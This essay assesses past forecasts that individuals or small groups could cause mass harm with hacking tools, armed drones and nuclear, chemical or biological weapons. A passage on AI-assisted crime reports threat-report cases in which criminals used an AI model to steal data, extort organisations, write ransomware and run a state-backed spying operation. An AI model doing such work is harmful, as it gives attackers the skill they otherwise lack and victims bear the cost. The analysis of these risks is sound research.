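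In 2016 three young American men, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, created Mirai, a program that took control of hundreds of thousands of poorly protected cameras, internet routers and other devices and used them to knock websites offline. They wanted to make money and to harm competitors in the business of hosting the game Minecraft. They then published the program, and other people began using it. That October a group that included a teenager tried to disrupt Sony's PlayStation network and accidentally made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for much of a day. The next month a British man, Daniel Kaye, used a version of Mirai to try to enlarge his own network of captured devices and accidentally cut off about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers.

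Lapsus$, a loose group with several teenage members, broke into companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Uber in 2021 and 2022. It stole data, demanded money and boasted in public. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2023 that the group wanted notoriety, money and amusement, and had mostly used cheap, well-known methods against companies with large security budgets. One member, Arion Kurtaj, broke into the games company Rockstar and published clips of an unreleased game while he was on bail in a hotel and the police had his laptop. Rockstar said the breach cost it $5 million. Doctors judged Kurtaj, who is autistic, unfit for a normal trial. A jury found that he had committed the acts, and in 2023 a judge sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely.

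The access and use claims are therefore both true for break-ins and disruption, and the access claim has been true since about the time people began making it. These cases provide little evidence about the mass-casualty claim, because the attackers wanted knowledge, status, free internet access or money, and none of them is known to have wanted to kill anyone. In 2002 Douglas Thomas, who had interviewed hundreds of hackers, told Congress that 99 percent of them lacked the skill to cause more than a minor inconvenience. The cases of Calce and Kaye suggest that he underestimated what people could do with other people's software, but minor inconvenience is still a fair description of most hacking.

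### Why software spreads and plant knowledge does not

Skill spreads differently in computing than in chemistry or bomb-making. A skilled programmer who writes a working attack puts much of their knowledge into the program, so other people can run it without understanding it. Each copy costs almost nothing, and because millions of computers use the same software, a program that works on one will often work on the rest. A worm also spreads by itself, so the number of computers it infects is a poor measure of its author's resources.

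Copying can also spread a government's capability to everyone else. In April 2017 unidentified people published hacking tools they had stolen from the NSA. Within three months, two of the most damaging worms on record had used one of them. The American and British governments blamed the first, WannaCry, on North Korea and the second, NotPetya, on Russia, but any competent criminal could have downloaded the same tool.

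Defences are just as easy to copy. A software company can write one patch and send it to every customer, and Smith expected the antivirus industry to respond to new viruses in this way. But many computer owners install patches late or never. In March 2017, about two months before WannaCry, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that both worms exploited.

Causing physical damage requires knowledge that is harder to copy. Most factories and utilities use computers to control pumps, valves and switches. An attacker who gains access to those computers must still understand how the particular plant works, what would damage it and how its staff and safety equipment would respond. Two water plants may run the same software but have different pipes, chemicals and emergency procedures. Some of this information is public. An analyst in the 2002 war game, for example, found many reports on where the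 electricity grid's bottlenecks were. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge held by the people who run the plant.

Weimann's Australian example was Vitek Boden, who released large amounts of raw sewage into parks and rivers in Queensland after the local council refused him a job. Boden had worked for the company that installed the sewage control system, so he was effectively an insider. Weimann dates the attack to April 2002, but it took place in early 2000. In an earlier American case, a disgruntled employee disabled the network that a California refinery used to warn its neighbours of accidents. The company discovered this in 1992, during a release of toxic substances.

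Two well-known stories of outsiders attacking water systems have not held up. A twelve-year-old hacker supposedly came within a few keystrokes of opening the gates of the Theodore Roosevelt Dam in Arizona in 1998, but reporters later established that he could not have controlled the dam. In 2021, officials in Oldsmar, Florida, announced that an intruder had tried to poison the town's water. Two years later, the former city manager said an employee had probably caused the incident by mistake, and the FBI said it could not confirm an intrusion.

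Lewis also argued in 2002 that utilities recover from failures quickly because they deal with them routinely. In December 2015, Russian state hackers who had spent months inside the networks of Ukrainian power companies cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. An individual might achieve something similar against a weaker target, but the Ukrainian case suggests that a long blackout is hard even for a government to cause.

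### States, criminals and deaths

The most destructive cyberattacks have come from states. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges at a plant that had no internet connection. Smithsonian Magazine's *Richard Clarke on Who Was Behind the Stuxnet Attack* recounts that the worm then spread to computers elsewhere. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially admitted it. *The New York Times* reported that the developers had tested it on centrifuges of the same type. A lone actor with the same programming skill would not have had that equipment.

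In 2012 a program called Shamoon ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Panetta called it probably the most destructive attack on a private company up to that time. American officials blamed Iran. NotPetya surpassed it in June 2017, when Russian military intelligence used the worm to attack Ukraine and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. NotPetya also hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft, which bore out Smith's warning about weapons that infect their owners.

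NotPetya resembles the attack in Clarke's story, in which a state's worm erases the software on computers across a country. Clarke was right about the kind of attacker and weapon. But NotPetya came nine years after the date in his story, hit a different country and caused mainly financial harm, with no deaths publicly linked to it.

Criminal groups have come closer to killing people, usually with *ransomware*, which makes a victim's files unreadable until the victim pays. In September 2020 ransomware disrupted a hospital in Düsseldorf, Germany, and an ambulance took a 78-year-old woman to another city instead, where she died. Prosecutors concluded that she would probably have died anyway. The criminals had meant to attack the university, and dropped their demand when police told them they had hit a hospital. In June 2025 a London hospital trust confirmed that a 2024 attack on the company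 that ran its blood tests had contributed to a patient's death by causing a long wait for a result.

Counting only confirmed cases probably understates the harm, because it is usually impossible to know whether a particular patient would have survived with faster treatment. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) compared death rates at American hospitals before and during ransomware attacks. It estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Deaths among patients with other insurance would add to the total. But these deaths were spread over many attacks and six years, so they do not fulfil a forecast of one attack that kills very many people.

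Criminals also caused one of the disruptions that forecasters had described. In May 2021 a ransomware attack locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline supplied nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol for several days. The attack caused no explosion, and the attackers said they had wanted only money.

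The record is strong evidence against the highest estimates of the danger. If the chance of a mass-casualty cyberattack had been 10 percent in every year since 1991, the probability of 35 years without one would be about 2.5 percent. At 2 percent a year, it would be 49 percent. But the early years are weaker evidence, because far fewer hospitals and factories were online. If we count only the last 15 years, the probability of no such attack at 10 percent a year rises to about 21 percent.

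### AI-assisted crime and the flaws of 2026

In August 2025 Anthropic published a threat report describing a criminal who had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The victims included health care providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. The criminal used Claude to do much of the technical work, help choose which data to steal and write the threats. Anthropic banned the criminal's accounts and concluded that one person had been able to do the work of a team.

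This case involved a lone actor, unlike Lapsus$, but the two had similar results. Teenagers in Lapsus$ broke into larger and better defended companies before ChatGPT existed, so this kind of access was possible without AI. AI appears to have saved the criminal time and removed the need for accomplices. Anthropic could not observe what the same person would have achieved without the model, so how much it increased their ability (the *uplift*) is unknown.

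The same report contains better evidence that AI can replace skill. Another criminal, apparently in Britain, used Claude to write ransomware and sold it for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have built the important parts alone. Buyers could already get ransomware from more capable programmers, so AI had added a less skilled seller to an existing market. Three months later, Anthropic reported a far more ambitious operation, in which an AI did most of the work of spying on about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed it to a group backed by the Chinese state.

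AI has also sped up the search for *vulnerabilities*, software mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 had been recorded that year by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

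At a steady 1.4 percent, doubling the number of recorded flaws from 50,000 to 100,000 also doubles the number that attackers use, from about 700 to about 1,400. The damage may not have doubled, because the count treats a flaw that one spy used once the same as a flaw that criminals used against thousands of companies. Many of the new entries also come from people trying to make software safer, and software makers can fix those flaws if they keep up with the reports. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI marked 217 as fixed, while another 4,866 had been sent to the software's maintainers.

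On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

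SC Media UK reported that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left unprotected, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. Defenders found the flaws first and many acted quickly, which may well have prevented harm. The episode also showed how exposed the web was, because criminals who discovered the same flaws first could have had weeks or months to use them before anyone wrote a fix.

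So far, these developments fit the earlier pattern. Individuals could already steal, extort and disrupt, and AI now lets them do so against more victims with less help. The pattern would change if an outsider used AI to learn how a particular plant works and then caused deaths there, because the lack of such knowledge has kept costly attacks from becoming deadly. Nobody had publicly reported such an attack by December 2026. The danger to hospitals is more immediate, since criminals can delay treatment without understanding medical equipment, and a person who can extort 17 organisations can include several hospitals.

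## Armed drones outside state hands

In the 2000s, experts mainly disagreed about whether terrorists had the engineering skill to build armed drones. Companies then began selling finished drones to hobbyists and photographers, and by the end of 2025 hundreds of armed groups had attacked with drones of some kind. Individuals can buy these commercial drones too, but the few known to have tried to use them as weapons have done very little harm.

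### Forecasts of the 2000s

In February 2002, Gormley (2002), an American missile specialist, told a Senate subcommittee that unmanned aircraft "could become the terrorist's weapon of choice" for delivering weapons of mass destruction against the United States. He meant cruise missiles and light aircraft converted to fly without a pilot, and he called the technical barriers to conversion minimal. As evidence that small aircraft could get through, he described three flights by individuals. In 1987 a 19-year-old German landed next to Red Square in Moscow, in 1994 a man crashed a plane on the White House grounds, and in January 2002 a 15-year-old flew a stolen plane into an office building in Florida. All three reached places that governments thought they were protecting, but the only people killed were two of the pilots.

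By 2005 Gormley was more cautious. In *Unmanned Air Vehicles as Terror Weapons*, he called a terrorist drone "a low-probability, but high-consequence threat". Bruce Simpson, a New Zealand engineer, had announced on a website that he was building a simple cruise missile in his garage, and told the BBC that a terrorist could do the same. The government stopped him before he could test it. Gormley objected that a person who can buy all the parts may still lack the tacit knowledge to make them work together, and this was his main reason for rating the threat improbable. He thought a terrorist group with every skill it needed would still take at least two years and require some outside help. Iraqi government engineers, working on a more ambitious missile conversion, had expected to need three to five years.

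In *Threat of Terrorism Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Miasnikov (2004) knew of no terrorist attack with a drone and thought one would be much harder to carry out than a car or suicide bombing, but he concluded that the threat was real and would grow. According to a security magazine article (Bartsch, 2017), one scenario in Miasnikov's report involved a drone spreading anthrax over a large city and causing about 123,000 deaths. The attacker in this scenario already has weapons-grade anthrax, which Aum Shinrikyo never managed to produce.

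Miasnikov later discovered that his report had influenced the police. In 2008, a regional branch of the Russian interior ministry cited it in an order instructing officers to work with model aircraft clubs to identify suspects. Miasnikov does not know whether this prevented any attacks or did more harm than good.

According to DefenceTalk's *Evaluating Novel Threats to the Homeland* (2008), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, compared drones and cruise missiles with suicide vests, car bombs and mortars, and asked which an attacker would choose for each type of attack. They concluded that drones and cruise missiles were a "niche threat". SpaceNews reported their reasoning that most adversaries would choose something cheaper, since the United States had plenty of poorly defended targets. They recommended spending on police work and export controls, which would also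 help against other kinds of attack. A later RAND paper described armed drones as "rarely transformative" and large-scale use by America's adversaries as unlikely, according to Shephard Media's *Threat of armed UAV proliferation questioned*.

### Forecasts of swarms

In November 2017 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. A salesman in the film presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill without a human operator. He says $25 million worth of them could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists. The film is fiction and gives no date or probability, so it can't be scored as a prediction. Russell defended its premise, arguing that autonomous weapons would become weapons of mass destruction because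 an attacker could launch as many as they wanted. The salesman's price would have been within Aum Shinrikyo's budget but far beyond almost any individual's.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), whose 26 authors included Amodei, made the clearest forecast about individuals. It covered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It said that more autonomy would allow "a greater amount of damage to be done by a single person", and that some of the most worrying attacks might come from individuals and small groups with very unusual aims. It predicted that attackers would gain on defenders in the near term, because defences were expensive while drones and software were spreading quickly. But it also noted that an attacker needs explosives as well as a drone, and that developed countries control explosives fairly well.

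Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had criticised *Slaughterbots*, took a middle position in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018). He wrote it a few weeks after 13 homemade drones attacked a Russian air base in Syria. He predicted more attacks of this kind, with more drones, greater autonomy and eventually cooperative swarms, but he did not think non-state attackers were likely to cause mass destruction.

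| Forecast | Who would attack | When | How deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gormley, 2002 | Terrorists | No date | Mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons |
| Miasnikov, 2004 | Terrorists | No date | About 123,000 deaths in one scenario |
| RAND, 2008 | Terrorists and other adversaries | No date | A niche threat |
| *Slaughterbots*, 2017 | Unknown attackers | Near future | Up to half a city |
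| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Organisations, small groups and individuals | About five years | "Very large-scale attacks" possible |
| Scharre, 2018 | Non-state groups | No date | Larger attacks, but not mass destruction |

### What armed groups did

Large organisations carried out the first successful attacks. The 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Miniature Menace* gives the first recorded case as an attack by Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, on Syrian rebels in 2013. Iran, Hezbollah's ally, had supplied the drone. In October 2016 an Islamic State drone carrying a bomb killed two Kurdish fighters in Iraq and wounded two French soldiers. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, suggested that this might have been the first successful terrorist attack of its type. Al-Qaeda had considered attacking the G8 summit in Genoa with a remote-controlled aircraft 15 years earlier,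 in 2001.

The Islamic State used drones almost daily while defending Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in 2016 and 2017. General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, said that up to 70 drones were in the air in one 24-hour period and that the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. Drone operators recorded their missions on standard forms, some of which were recovered in Mosul. The Islamic State was a large organisation with a procurement network, training and territory. Even so, its car bombs killed many more people than its drones did, which is consistent with RAND's comparison.

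A much smaller group tried to kill Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 4 August 2018, when two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas where he was speaking. The government said that seven soldiers were injured, but Maduro was unharmed. In October 2025 Belgian police arrested three young adults in Antwerp on suspicion of planning to attack politicians, including the prime minister, and prosecutors said there were signs that they intended to use a drone. Neither plot killed anyone.

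Armed drones have since become common among insurgents and criminals. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), from the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED), counts 469 non-state groups, including militias, gangs and drug cartels, that had attacked with drones in the previous five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. But more than 90 percent of the attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025).

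UNMAS (2026), the UN's mine clearance service, dates criminal use of explosive drones in Latin America to 2017 and lists six affected countries, including Mexico, Colombia and Brazil. KEYT, an American television station, reports that ACLED recorded about 670 armed-drone events in the region between 2018 and August 2026, more than 72 percent of them after the start of 2025. That is about two a month before 2025 and 24 a month since. Paddy Ginn, who studies organised crime, describes a change from experiments to "structured and repeatable operational use" in Greater Belize Media's *Drones Are Becoming Organized Crime's Weapon of Choice Across Latin America*.

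Mexican cartels took up armed drones several years before most Colombian groups, but Colombia has now overtaken Mexico. The Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026) calls Colombia the centre of drone warfare in the Americas. Two counts of attacks there have risen steeply. According to The Guardian, ACLED counted 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while Colombia's defence ministry counted none in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 333 in 2025. Different counting rules probably explain part of the gap, since ACLED (2026) says it records a drone strike during a gun battle as part of the battle.

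The drone attacks have killed few people relative to their number. Diálogo Américas, a magazine published by the US military, reports more than 350 attacks in 2025, with 15 people killed and 170 wounded, or about one death for every 23 attacks. These figures appear to cover Colombia alone. The attacks also frighten villagers, pin down soldiers and help armed groups control territory. Drones helped drive more than 54,000 people from their homes in Colombia's Catatumbo region, according to a report cited by Greater Belize Media.

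Insurgents in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, are also adopting armed drones. ADF Magazine, another US military publication, reports nearly 60 drone attacks by African insurgents in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024. JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, and a separatist movement in northern Mali carried out more than half of them. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports more than 100 cases of drone violence by JNIM alone over three years. The two counts are hard to reconcile, which suggests that analysts disagree about what to include.

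Drones kill far more people when states supply them. In Sudan's civil war, drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Deaths rose by 600 percent in a year while attacks rose by 81 percent, so the average attack became almost four times as deadly. Several governments supply the army, and the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting it, get their drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. In September 2025, a Rapid Support Forces drone hit a mosque in El Fasher and killed more than 70 people.

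The deadliest drone attack that insurgents may have carried out hit a graduation ceremony at a military academy in Homs, Syria, in October 2023. The government blamed terrorists and reported 89 dead, while others counted more than 100. Nobody claimed responsibility. If insurgents did carry it out, they probably belonged to a large organisation.

### What individuals did

The best-known American plots ended in arrests by undercover agents. In 2011 the FBI arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, a physics graduate living near Boston who planned to attack the Pentagon and the Capitol with explosives on remote-controlled aircraft. According to Global Risk Insights, he was arrested as he took delivery of explosives and automatic weapons. His suppliers were undercover agents, and he was later sentenced to 17 years in prison.

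In November 2024 the FBI arrested Skyler Philippi, a 24-year-old with white supremacist views, who prosecutors say was about to fly a drone carrying explosives into an electricity substation in Nashville. He had sought the explosives from his supposed accomplices, who worked for the FBI. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, a legal term broad enough to have covered the Boston Marathon bombs.

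Neither man had any trouble getting an aircraft, but both lacked explosives, and trying to get some led them to the police. This is some evidence that controls on explosives work as Brundage and colleagues said. But undercover operations tend to catch people who ask for help, so they provide little evidence about people who don't. These two plots, like others that the police joined early, are also poor evidence about access.

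Other individuals did fly drones at a target. In April 2015 a man protesting against nuclear power landed a drone carrying a small amount of slightly radioactive sand on the roof of the Japanese prime minister's office. Nobody noticed it for almost two weeks. In 2019 a Pennsylvania man, Jason Muzzicato, used a drone to drop small homemade explosives near his former girlfriend's home, according to prosecutors. Nobody was hurt in either case. Muzzicato's case is more troubling because he seems to have managed every stage alone, although on a tiny scale and for a private grudge.

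An individual may not need a weapon to cause disruption. In December 2018, reported drone sightings closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day and disrupted travel for about 140,000 passengers. Police never found a culprit, and it is still uncertain whether there was a drone.

No lone actor is publicly known to have caused mass casualties with a drone. But very few seem to have made a real attempt, so the lack of mass casualties is weak evidence about what a capable person could do. If there had been five serious attempts, each with a 30 percent chance of killing somebody, the probability of no deaths would still be 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent.

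### Why drones spread so quickly

Gormley was cautious in 2005 because making an aircraft fly itself reliably was a hard integration problem. Over the next ten years, consumer electronics companies solved it. Brundage and colleagues recalled that drones had been unstable and difficult to fly a decade earlier but could now steady themselves. The companies made these improvements for photographers and hobbyists, but they worked just as well for any other buyer. An armed group no longer had to find an aeronautical engineer, because much of the necessary engineering was built into the drone.

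Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019) similarly argue in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* that early drones were too expensive, unreliable or complicated for armed groups, whose first attempts mostly disappointed them, and that the breakthrough came after consumer drones improved. Chávez and Swed, in *Off The Shelf*, add that commercial drones are an affordable substitute for military ones in some tasks. The difference between Colombia and Sudan suggests that they are not a substitute in every task.

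Americans registered more than 670,000 drones in 2016 and 2017, and one Chinese company, DJI, had about 70 percent of world consumer sales. With so many legitimate buyers, governments could not restrict drones as tightly as plutonium or even explosives. Brundage and colleagues thought that having so few large manufacturers might make the hardware easier to regulate, for example by requiring drones to be harder to tamper with. Many consumer drones got software that kept them away from airports, but the attacks continued to spread.

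The war in Ukraine then gave a great many people experience with attack drones. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies trained thousands of drone pilots, and factories on both sides were soon making small attack drones by the million. Tacit knowledge can spread unusually quickly in a war on this scale. Many Colombians, most of them former soldiers, have fought for Ukraine, and some have since gone home. In 2025 Ukrainian investigators were reportedly looking into whether people with links to Mexican cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign units to learn to fly attack drones.

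The war probably accelerated the spread of armed drones that the consumer market had started, but it is hard to say by how much. The timing fits Colombia, where attacks rose from almost none in 2023 to hundreds in 2025. But the Islamic State was using armed drones more than five years before the invasion, and Mexican cartels had them by 2021. Consumer drones also kept getting better and cheaper during the war, and would have done so without it.

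### What one person still lacks

An individual can now buy the drone itself, which used to be the hardest part, but an organised programme still has several advantages. It can get explosives through smugglers, captured stocks or a friendly government. It has somewhere to practise, and can lose dozens of drones and learn from each failure. It can also divide the work so that nobody needs every skill. A lone actor has to do everything without attracting attention, and will probably be caught or killed after the first attack.

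At the Colombian rate of 15 deaths in 350 attacks, even a person who carried out ten attacks would kill only about 0.4 people on average. This estimate is crude. The targets in Colombia were mostly police, soldiers and rival fighters, many of them armed and expecting trouble, and civilians would be less prepared. But the Colombian groups had experienced pilots and a steady supply of explosives, which most individuals lack.

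Individuals also have alternatives to drones, as RAND's researchers pointed out. In 2010 a man angry about his taxes flew his own light aircraft into an office building in Austin, Texas, killing himself and one other person. None of the individual drone cases described here caused as many deaths. Lone attackers with guns or vehicles have killed dozens.

### How the forecasts turned out

Gormley and Miasnikov were right that terrorists would use drones, but the attacks came more than a decade after their warnings. They worried most about a single aircraft spreading germs or chemicals over a city, whereas armed groups have mostly used large numbers of small drones carrying small explosives. In 2005 Gormley considered model aircraft and thought their limited carrying capacity counted against them, which was true for mass killing but not for harassing an army. The biological attack they feared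 has not happened, and better drones did not make the germs easier to produce.

RAND's 2008 study, which covered only the United States, has been right so far about that country. Applied more widely, its argument wrongly assumes that drones would stay expensive compared with the alternatives. By 2016 a useful drone cost less than a car, and insurgents who already had plenty of car bombs wanted drones as well. The later judgement that armed drones are "rarely transformative" has also held up poorly, since they nearly halted an army's advance in Mosul and changed how both sides fight in Ukraine.

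Scharre has the best record of the forecasters discussed here. Drone attacks did become more frequent and larger, and no non-state group has used drones as a weapon of mass destruction in the sense that *Slaughterbots* suggested, or come close to killing half a city with them. The attacks in Homs and El Fasher were mass killings, but on the scale of a large bomb.

No one person carried out a very large attack with drones in the five years that Brundage and colleagues considered, which ended in 2023. This does not refute them, because they described what might become possible and gave no probability. Their forecast about individuals depended on software that would let one person fly several drones at once. Most of the drones that spread through Mexico, Colombia and the Sahel had a human pilot, who can generally fly only one at a time.

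## What decided the outcomes

Hundreds of armed groups started using drones within about ten years of drones becoming a consumer product, but no group has built a nuclear bomb in the half century since Taylor warned that one might. The table compares the main forecasts. An actor counts as successful if it carried out an attack of the predicted kind that hurt people or, for computer attacks, caused serious disruption, even if the attack was much smaller than the forecaster feared.

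| Forecast | Smallest actor that succeeded | Worst known result by a lone actor | Barrier that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-made atomic bombs (Taylor, 1973) | None outside governments | None | Fissile material |
| Nuclear terrorism by 2014 (Allison, 2004) | None | None | Fissile material |
| Imitators of the Tokyo sarin attack (1995) | Insurgent organisations | No mass casualties | Making and dispersing an effective agent |
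| A chemical or biological attack in the United States within ten years (Clarke, 2000) | One insider, if the FBI was right about Ivins | Five deaths | For outsiders, obtaining and producing a deadly agent |
| Thousands or millions of people able to cause a biological disaster by 2020 (Rees) | None known | None known | Skill, or a lack of willing people |
| Individuals doing great damage with a computer (Gove, 1995) | One person | About 900,000 customers cut off | None, for disruption |
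| A "digital Pearl Harbor" (1991 onwards) | None, including states | No mass casualties | Knowledge of particular plants, or motive |
| Terrorist drones (Gormley, 2002) | A small group, which reportedly injured seven soldiers | No deaths known | Explosives and practice |

The entries in the last column are judgements, and most have competing explanations. The third column is easier to interpret. Lone actors did serious harm in two situations: when they could run or copy finished software, and when an employer had already supplied the materials, training and laboratory. Any good explanation has to account for both situations.

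### Tacit knowledge

The classic evidence that written instructions are not enough comes from ordinary laser research. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) followed the spread of a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. The device was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with access to unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on somebody from it.

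The inventors could not have written everything down, because they did not know which details mattered. Collins gave an example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put one heavy component on the bench, which made a wire too long for the laser to work. Those who had seen a working laser copied its awkward metal frame, which happened to keep the wire short. Visitors could also learn the wrong lesson. Those from one laboratory came away believing that they had to machine two parts very precisely, which they found impossible, while an American laboratory successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

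However, some of the missing knowledge was withheld rather than tacit. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth "but not the whole truth". By 1974 two or three companies were selling the laser, so a laboratory could have one without being able to build it. A British laboratory bought one after its own attempt failed.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if a whole generation of designers retired without training successors, the world would partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper version of the argument, recounts how the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945. Soviet physicists tried to copy it and still took four years, slightly longer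 than the Americans had needed for the original. But they also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from a lack of skill.

Dennis describes a better test in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal. When the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its designers had fissile material and full access to the secrets of Los Alamos, but their first two test devices fizzled, one so weakly that it left the test tower standing. The designers had made the task harder by trying new materials and techniques, so this case doesn't isolate the effect of skill either. Dennis also cites press reports that in 1982 China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two weapons. He thinks the gift hardly sped up the Pakistani programme.

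Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that their research does not rule out a crude device, built fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. Neither work therefore supports the claim that a group with stolen uranium would be certain to fail.

The case that tacit knowledge matters is stronger in biology, because living things behave less predictably than metal. *Barriers to bioweapons*, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley based on archives and interviews with American and Soviet weapons scientists, compares those two countries' programmes with the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo. The United States spent almost three decades on biological weapons and never produced one that suited its armed forces. The Soviet Union spent more and made anthrax by the ton, but still fell short of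 what its leaders wanted. Aum lost some of its know-how just by moving its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

Reviewing the book in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, Philip Egert wrote that no research or weapons programme supported a former US official's claim that the world was "one rogue microbiologist away" from a potentially devastating attack. In the same roundtable, Jacques Hymans called the lone terrorist with a basement weapon of mass destruction "a complete Hollywood fantasy". But Hymans also raised the best objection to relying on the book in this way, which is that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never defines success. Armies want a weapon that they can store, aim and use without harming their own troops, but a terrorist may want none of that. The Soviet programme was still struggling to make a proper battlefield weapon years after anthrax from one of its plants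 accidentally killed dozens of people. South Africa's programme, which the book treats as a failure, supplied the assassination weapons it was mainly asked for.

Tacit knowledge is a good explanation for the biological cases. Aum lacked experience with bacteria and failed, whereas the anthrax attacker, if he was Ivins, had 20 years of it. But the barrier can disappear when somebody turns the skill into a product. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. The same happened with drones and hacking tools.

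### Controlled materials and consumer goods

A government can control a material when few people have a legitimate use for it, few can make it and nothing can substitute for it. Fissile material meets all these conditions. Explosives meet them only partly, since mines and quarries need large amounts, but officials can license the buyers and question anyone else who asks for them. The American drone plotters who tried to get explosives ended up dealing with undercover agents.

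Common industrial chemicals are much harder to control because so many businesses use them. Pathogens are a mixed case. Few laboratories hold the most dangerous strains, which probably kept the anthrax strain used in 2001 away from outsiders. But bacteria multiply, so counting vials is much less reassuring than counting fuel rods, and locks don't stop people who are authorized to open them. Controls on materials hardly apply to software.

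Access to materials explains the nuclear record better than any other factor, but it does not explain the chemical record. Aum and al-Qaeda in Iraq both got the chemicals they wanted and still made poor weapons. Forest (2012), in *Framework for Analyzing the Future Threat of WMD Terrorism*, observed that the number of private companies dealing in chemical, biological and nuclear materials and technology had grown over several decades without any meaningful rise in attacks.

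In *Power to the People* (2020), the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes closed innovation, in which governments pay for a technology and restrict it, from open innovation, in which companies sell it to anyone. Nuclear weapons came from closed innovation. Dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 for mining and construction, spread openly, and within about 15 years revolutionaries were throwing dynamite bombs at heads of state. Cronin argues that violent groups and individuals seldom adopt the most advanced technology and tend to choose things that are cheap, simple, portable and useful for many purposes, often after other people have fixed the faults.

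The cases mostly support Cronin's theory. Drones and hacking tools spread quickly to violent or criminal users, while nuclear and biological weapons did not. The theory also explains why forecasters who concentrated on the most frightening technologies so often focused on the wrong ones. It is less useful for predicting which product will spread next, because anything that has spread will look simple in hindsight. Mail-order DNA is cheap and available to many customers, but using it still takes training, so an analyst in 2005 could have used Cronin's list to argue either that it would spread or that it would not.

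Her theory also deals mainly with who gets a technology, and less with how many people they kill with it. Attackers killed crowds with dynamite once they had it, but they mostly have not done so with small drones.

### Integration

Biological programmes with skilled people and ample materials still struggled because nobody coordinated the work. Arms Control Association's *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, describes a kind of manager who can connect basic research to production and use. American facilities often lacked such managers. Soviet facilities had them, but scientists there feared punishment so much that some faked results. Iraq replaced many experienced scientists with loyal party members.

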